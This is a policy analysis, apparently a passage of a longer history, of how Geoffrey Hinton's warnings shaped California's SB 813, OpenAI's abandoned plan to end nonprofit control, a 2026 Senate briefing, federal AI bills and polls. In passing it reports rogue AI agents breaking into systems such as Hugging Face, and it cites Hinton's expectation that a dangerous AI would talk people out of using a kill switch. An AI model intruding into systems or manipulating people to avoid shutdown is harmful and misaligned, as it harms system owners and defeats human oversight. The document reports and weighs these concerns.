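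By July 2026 the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which largely copies SB 53 but brings back independent audits, required every year. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. This is a striking change in OpenAI's position since 2024, though a company may find an audit of its own published plan easier to accept than a ban on releasing dangerous models.

### SB 813, the bill that passed

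On 17 April 2025 Hinton signed a letter supporting a very different approach, SB 813. The letter, published with 21 signatures by the bill's sponsor, Fathom (2025), called the bill the best-designed model of AI governance yet. As the bill then stood, the attorney general would accredit private bodies of experts, civil society figures and industry leaders to write safety standards and assess AI developers against them. Joining was voluntary, and developers who joined would get certain protections under state law if they were sued.

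Eight months earlier, Hinton and his colleagues had written that California could not simply rely on voluntary commitments when companies had such large incentives to ignore them. The two letters are compatible if the legal protection is valuable enough to give companies a financial reason to accept outside scrutiny. But companies could shop around for a lenient assessor and still receive the protection. The assessors' quality therefore matters far more than it would have under SB 1047, which would have let the state sue regardless of what an auditor found.

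Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, but by then legislators had removed much of the incentive. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a system for approving independent assessors by January 2028. No company has to hire an assessor, and those that do may pay the assessor as long as the fee does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is much weaker protection than Hinton endorsed.

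SB 813 is nevertheless the only bill in this history that Hinton demonstrably backed and that became law. He supported it 17 months before the signing, so he could have influenced its passage. But in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, instead cited the recommendations of Newsom's expert group, that week's news about the dangers of AI agents, and inaction in Washington. The final Senate vote was 37 to 0, so the bill probably didn't need Hinton's support to pass.

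### What nonprofit control meant at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, where AGI means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The charity raised about $130 million from donors, far less than it needed, so in 2019 it created a for-profit company that could take investors' money but remained under the charity's control.

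Under this arrangement, the charity's board ran the company and had a legal duty to put the mission before profit. If the board failed in that duty, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could take it to court. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, and the earliest investors could receive at most 100 times their stake. Any returns above the cap, and any AGI, would go to the charity.

In 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The corporation would run the business. The charity that had been in charge would own shares in the corporation and pay for work in health care, education and science, but would no longer have control. On the podcast episode *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), Hedley,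 a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, said the weakness of such corporations is that only shareholders can sue if the directors get the balance wrong, and shareholders rarely object when directors put profit first.

### Hinton's argument and OpenAI's answer

Hinton set out his objection in a short statement in December 2024. As premises, it runs:

1. OpenAI made safety promises as a charity.
2. It received tax and other benefits because it was one.
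3. If it may drop the promises when they become inconvenient, other AI developers will learn that such promises do not bind.
4. So the court should not let it.

The argument is about keeping promises, and it holds whether or not one shares Hinton's fears about superintelligence. But the first two premises show only that OpenAI owes the public something. Money could perhaps be enough, and a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofit leaders was asking the attorney general to make sure OpenAI paid enough of it. The third premise is also awkward, because if the courts hold OpenAI to its structure permanently, future founders may decide never to start as a charity.

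Hinton's statement also doesn't address whether nonprofit control made OpenAI any safer. The nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman but could not prevent his return, and on the same podcast Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, concluded that Altman and the investors would hold real power whatever the documents provided. Critics cited OpenAI's broken promise of compute for safety research as a reason to preserve nonprofit control, but OpenAI broke that promise under nonprofit control. Still, strengthening a board's weak powers is easier than giving powers to a board that has none.

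OpenAI answered that it needed to restructure to raise money. In a court filing, it argued that all its significant competitors could offer ordinary shares to investors and staff, and that its own structure made both harder to attract. Hemmadi (2025), in *Hinton blasts OpenAI's bid to become for-profit firm*, reported that OpenAI considered the change essential to keep advancing AI. Its investors' conditions support the funding argument. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, noted that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round.

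*Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Whitmer and colleagues, April 2025) was the best reply to OpenAI. It pointed out that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the profit caps and wanted a simpler share structure, but not why this required the charity to give up control. A company can sell ordinary shares and still have a controlling owner. The paper also argued that no price could compensate the charity for losing control, because its purpose was to see that AGI turned out well, and no amount of money would buy it as much influence over that as it already had. This fills the gap in Hinton's argument by explaining why a payment would not settle the debt.

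### What Hinton did and what followed

On 29 December 2024 Encode (2024), a youth-led advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, filed an amicus brief (arguments from someone outside the case) in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Encode asked the judge to block the restructuring while the case went on. Hinton played a small part by supplying the statement above, which Encode put in its press release. The brief did not stop the plan, and OpenAI was still pursuing it in April.

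Hinton was then one of more than 30 people to sign *Not for Private Gain*, which went to the two attorneys general on 17 April 2025. Two other Nobel laureates, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, also signed. In a further statement, Hinton said he wanted OpenAI to carry out its mission "instead of enriching their investors", and that he was happy to see an effort that did not involve Musk, according to the newsletter Obsolete. His December statement had accompanied a brief on Musk's side. Joining a separate effort was sensible, since California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had just refused to let Musk sue in the state's name, partly because Musk owned a competitor.

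OpenAI said in reply to the April letter that its nonprofit would be "strengthened". In May it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and in October 2025 it recapitalised, subject to conditions from the two attorneys general.

The reversal came soon after the letter and gave the signatories the main thing they had asked for. But they had asked for much more than control. Hedley and colleagues wanted OpenAI to keep:

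- a duty to the mission that attorneys general could enforce, with profit below it;
- the caps on investors' returns;
- the charity's ownership of AGI;
- an old promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first.

They also wanted a board with its own staff and budget, and with a majority of members who had no financial interest in the company. A nonprofit can keep formal control but lose most of what made that control valuable. In the podcast, released on 22 May, Hedley said that under the new plan profits above the cap would go to shareholders, and that the enforceable duty and the ownership of AGI were also at risk.

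Hinton's contribution even to the reversal is hard to identify among the other causes. OpenAI needed the approval of both attorneys general, and both offices were already looking into the plan when he signed the letter. Musk was suing, with formal support from former employees and from Meta. If Hinton had declined to sign, the attorneys general would have received the same legal argument from the same lawyers, with two Nobel laureates among the signatories instead of three.

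## Whether his warnings moved lawmakers and the public

Hinton has made his case to Congress in person and in letters. His effect there should be easier to trace than his effect on the public, because senators explain publicly what they propose and why. The evidence about public opinion is thinner. It consists of polls and a few experiments, none of which seems designed to measure the effect of Hinton or his prize.

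### Georgetown and the Senate briefing

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has been Hinton's main contact in Washington. On 18 November 2025 they discussed AI at Georgetown University, where they warned about job losses and the lack of regulation (Combs, 2025, *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*). Sanders was already worried about job losses. Six weeks earlier he had published a Senate staff report warning that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade.

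On 16 September 2026 Sanders convened a private, hour-long briefing for senators of both parties. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, lists the speakers as Hinton, Future of Life Institute co-founder Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that no AI company was due to speak. At the Senate's 2023 AI forums, by contrast, senators had asked technology executives which rules they could accept.

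Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. According to Ma, he later told the *Atlantic* that the comparison with the FDA was the argument that resonated with lawmakers. He also cautioned that the senators who came were already concerned.

That caution makes the briefing much weaker evidence. An argument that appeals to people who are already worried may not move others, and because the meeting was closed, the public account of what worked comes from one of the speakers. Hinton was also not the only one making the argument. Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI" too, according to Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. Hinton began using the comparison publicly only after the briefing, so the meeting may have influenced his pitch more than anyone's vote.

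Hinton did attract publicity. Within a week, Fourlis (2026) reported his "maybe a year" warning to Greek readers in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The article introduced him as a Nobel laureate, but its headline called him the "godfather of AI", as American headlines do. Journalists used that nickname well before October 2024, and it would probably have got him coverage without the prize.

### What senators said had moved them

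When Sanders invited his colleagues to the briefing, he cited a viral post by Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic and believed that neither it nor OpenAI, another former employer, took the dangers seriously. Hinton was on the programme, but Sanders gave Coxon's resignation as the reason for holding the briefing.

In the clearest statement by senators about changing minds, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that attacks by rogue AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Solender (2026) quoted them in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* the day before Hinton's briefing, and reported that several bipartisan efforts had begun in the week since current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI had gone public with their fears. By 11 September, senators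 of both parties were demanding information from OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026).

By the time Hinton spoke on the 16th, senators had already heard about break-ins by AI agents, warnings from inside the companies and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Any of these could have alarmed them without him. The insiders' warnings also had the advantage of more recent experience, since Coxon had only just left the industry and Hinton had left in 2023.

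Senators continued to give similar reasons after the briefing. In a letter on 19 November, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained to two party colleagues that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI. The letter refers to warnings from unnamed "AI experts" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Maryland senator replied with a plan that cited recent cyber disruptions and fears about AI hacking.

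In spring 2026, a witness before the Senate health and labour committee was asked whether experts such as Hinton were overstating the risk of extinction. Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk* (2026), a summary written by AI, reports that the witness said they were not, and that the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%". If the summary is accurate, people had begun to use Hinton's level of alarm as a reference point for their own. That is a kind of influence, though it may not change how lawmakers vote.

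No one appears to have published a count of how often members of Congress and newspapers mentioned Hinton, or extinction, before and after October 2024. Such a count would help show whether the prize made him more prominent, but even a sharp rise would be hard to interpret because AI itself became a much bigger subject over the same period.

### What Congress did

Congress was working on AI bills well before the September alarm. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a bipartisan draft in June and a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise and those who wanted sweeping rules. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill in September 2025, before the Georgetown event.

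By mid-September 2026 there were several proposals. Most of the details below come from Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The Senate negotiators' ideas come from Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) covers the last row.

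| Proposal | What it would do | How well it matches Hinton's demands |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | The Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Well: he wants independent testing |
| Obernolte and Trahan (Frontier Act) | Large developers publish safety frameworks; state laws on AI development lapse for three years | Poorly: it relies on disclosure |
| Lieu and Moran | Powerful models must have a "kill switch", and Homeland Security can order shutdowns | Poorly |
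| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers owe a "duty of care"; the government can block unsafe models; federal law overrides state AI laws | Partly: it resembles pre-release approval |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency | Well: he signed a call for such a ban in 2025 |

The kill-switch bill fits Hinton's views poorly because he expects a dangerous system to talk people out of using the switch. According to reports, none of the five would set aside the share of computing power he wants for safety research.

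The dates also suggest that the briefing did not have a large effect. Reporters had described the first four proposals by 15 September, and Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill the following week. Only the bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar came afterwards, on 23 September. Sanders already backed legislation to pause AI development, so that bill isn't evidence that Hinton persuaded him either.

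After the briefing, the Senate talks stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, said the committee would not act before the November election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported this on 29 September, 13 days after Hinton had told reporters that time was short. Cruz's explanation was that the two parties had not agreed on the text.

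Obstacles to a broad AI bill were in place before Hinton arrived. On the morning of the briefing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, quoted Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, as saying that such a bill "would be impossible" before the midterms. Kennedy was pushing a narrower bill for a kill switch that companies would control. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, thought companies could regulate themselves and worried about losing the country's lead over China. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The House was about to leave for six weeks. One hour with three researchers was unlikely to overcome these obstacles, so the stalled talks are weak evidence of how persuasive Hinton was.

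The prospects for legislation changed when Democrats won both chambers in the election. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen wrote their letters as part of a contest over who should be Senate majority leader. Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human control. Van Hollen wanted mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers. According to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), Senate Democrats were by then debating how to set up guardrails quickly. Candidates for leader now needed an AI plan, which would have been hard to imagine when Hinton won his prize.

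Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that in early December these were still plans for the next Congress. The new members take their seats in January 2027, which would leave them about eight months of Hinton's year. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes there. A bill would then need the signature of a president who thinks the danger is a hoax, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

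The evaluations in Senator Van Hollen's plan are close to what Hinton asked for after the slowdown call, but this is weak evidence of Hinton's influence because others wanted much the same thing. Hawley and Blumenthal had already demanded government testing, and Amodei had offered to let evaluators into Anthropic.

### Public opinion before and after the prize

Polls show that most Americans are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That is close to the worry Hinton has been trying to spread. But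 both polls were taken after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and neither shows what people thought before he won the prize or why they were worried.

A longer series from the Pew Research Center covers the right period. Pew has repeatedly asked large random samples of Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said more concerned went like this:

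| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

The figure barely changed between the last two surveys, one taken before the prize and one after. It had jumped 14 points earlier, between December 2022 and August 2023. Hinton resigned from Google and gave many interviews during that period, so he may have contributed. But in the same months most people became aware of ChatGPT, GPT-4 was released, and two open letters about AI risk were widely reported. The effects of these events can't be separated using the survey data.

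Pew's question is also too broad to measure the prize's effect well. Somebody who answers "more concerned" might be thinking of jobs, fake videos or their children's homework. Sampling error would hide a change of a point or two, and the prize might have made people who were already worried about AI more worried about extinction in particular without changing the total. Still, the series makes it unlikely that Hinton's Nobel Prize caused a large, lasting shift in general concern.

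Experiments on climate change suggest why one more expert warning might do little. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Those participants came away with a much more accurate idea of what scientists think. Their own belief and worry rose very little, by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and their support for public action did not directly increase.

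Hinton's position is weaker in that AI researchers disagree in public and LeCun is as easy to quote as he is. But many people are still forming a view of AI, whereas most made up their minds about climate change long ago, so an early warning from someone who helped invent AI may count for more. Hinton has also repeated his message for more than three years, and an experiment with a single message can't measure the effect of that repetition.

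### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings have long argued that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits.

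In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. It does not rule out a slower effect from years of coverage, and the experiment did not test Hinton's own warnings.

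The objection is more plausible for Congress, where time is limited. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why Democrats should panic when they could use existing laws. They also suggested that AI companies might want a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly, and might be using safety as an excuse. That suspicion is reasonable for the companies but doesn't apply to Hinton, who does not run one and was warning about AI before any of them asked to slow down.

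Senators still seem concerned with present harms. In his letter, Hickenlooper raises young people's careers, household energy bills and farmers' water before catastrophic risk. Van Hollen's plan covers the costs of data centres as well as safety. Hinton spent part of his Nobel banquet speech on surveillance and phishing, and coverage of his Georgetown appearance with Sanders gave prominence to job losses.

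A more specific danger is that Congress may override state AI laws in exchange for federal rules on catastrophic risk, as the Senate draft would have done. Several states have laws against deepfakes or biased hiring software, and if the override were broad enough, fear of extinction could help pass a bill that weakened them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, has said she opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. The possibility of such a bill seems a better reason for concern than anything Hoes and Gilardi measured, though Congress has not yet passed one.

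### Sanders, Trump and Republican listeners

Hinton attacked Trump on CNN in December 2025 and in the *Guardian* in October 2026, and his main ally in the Senate is Bernie Sanders, the country's best-known socialist. This could make it easier for Republicans to dismiss Hinton.

*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Floyd Jiuyun Zhang, 2023) gives the worry some support. In an experiment, Zhang told a randomly chosen group among about 4,000 Americans that the science journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who were told trusted *Nature* much less, and fewer of them asked to see its articles on vaccines. Their trust in scientists generally also fell, while Biden supporters hardly changed. If Hinton's attacks work the same way, he loses Republicans and gains almost nobody. The comparison is limited, however,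 because Hinton is a person rather than a journal, and the pandemic was already bitterly partisan in a way that AI safety is not.

Some Republicans still worry about AI despite Hinton's politics. Hawley, Kennedy and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran, all Republicans, have AI safety bills, and Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's talk of a hoax. On 15 September 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. Bannon and Hinton had both signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Tegmark told Fox that concern about AI was bringing such people together.

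Bannon's agreement with Sanders shows that a Republican can share Hinton's fear, but not that Republicans listen to Hinton. Hawley, after all, cited rogue agents. A poll would be better evidence than joint appearances if it asked voters of each party how much they trust Hinton before and after hearing what he says about Trump.

This probably hurt him little in 2026, because Trump and Johnson had their own reasons to oppose regulation. It could hurt him more in 2027, when a bill will need at least a few Republican votes in the Senate. But Republicans can get much the same warning from other people. On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, testified to a subcommittee that Hawley chairs. He gave a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).
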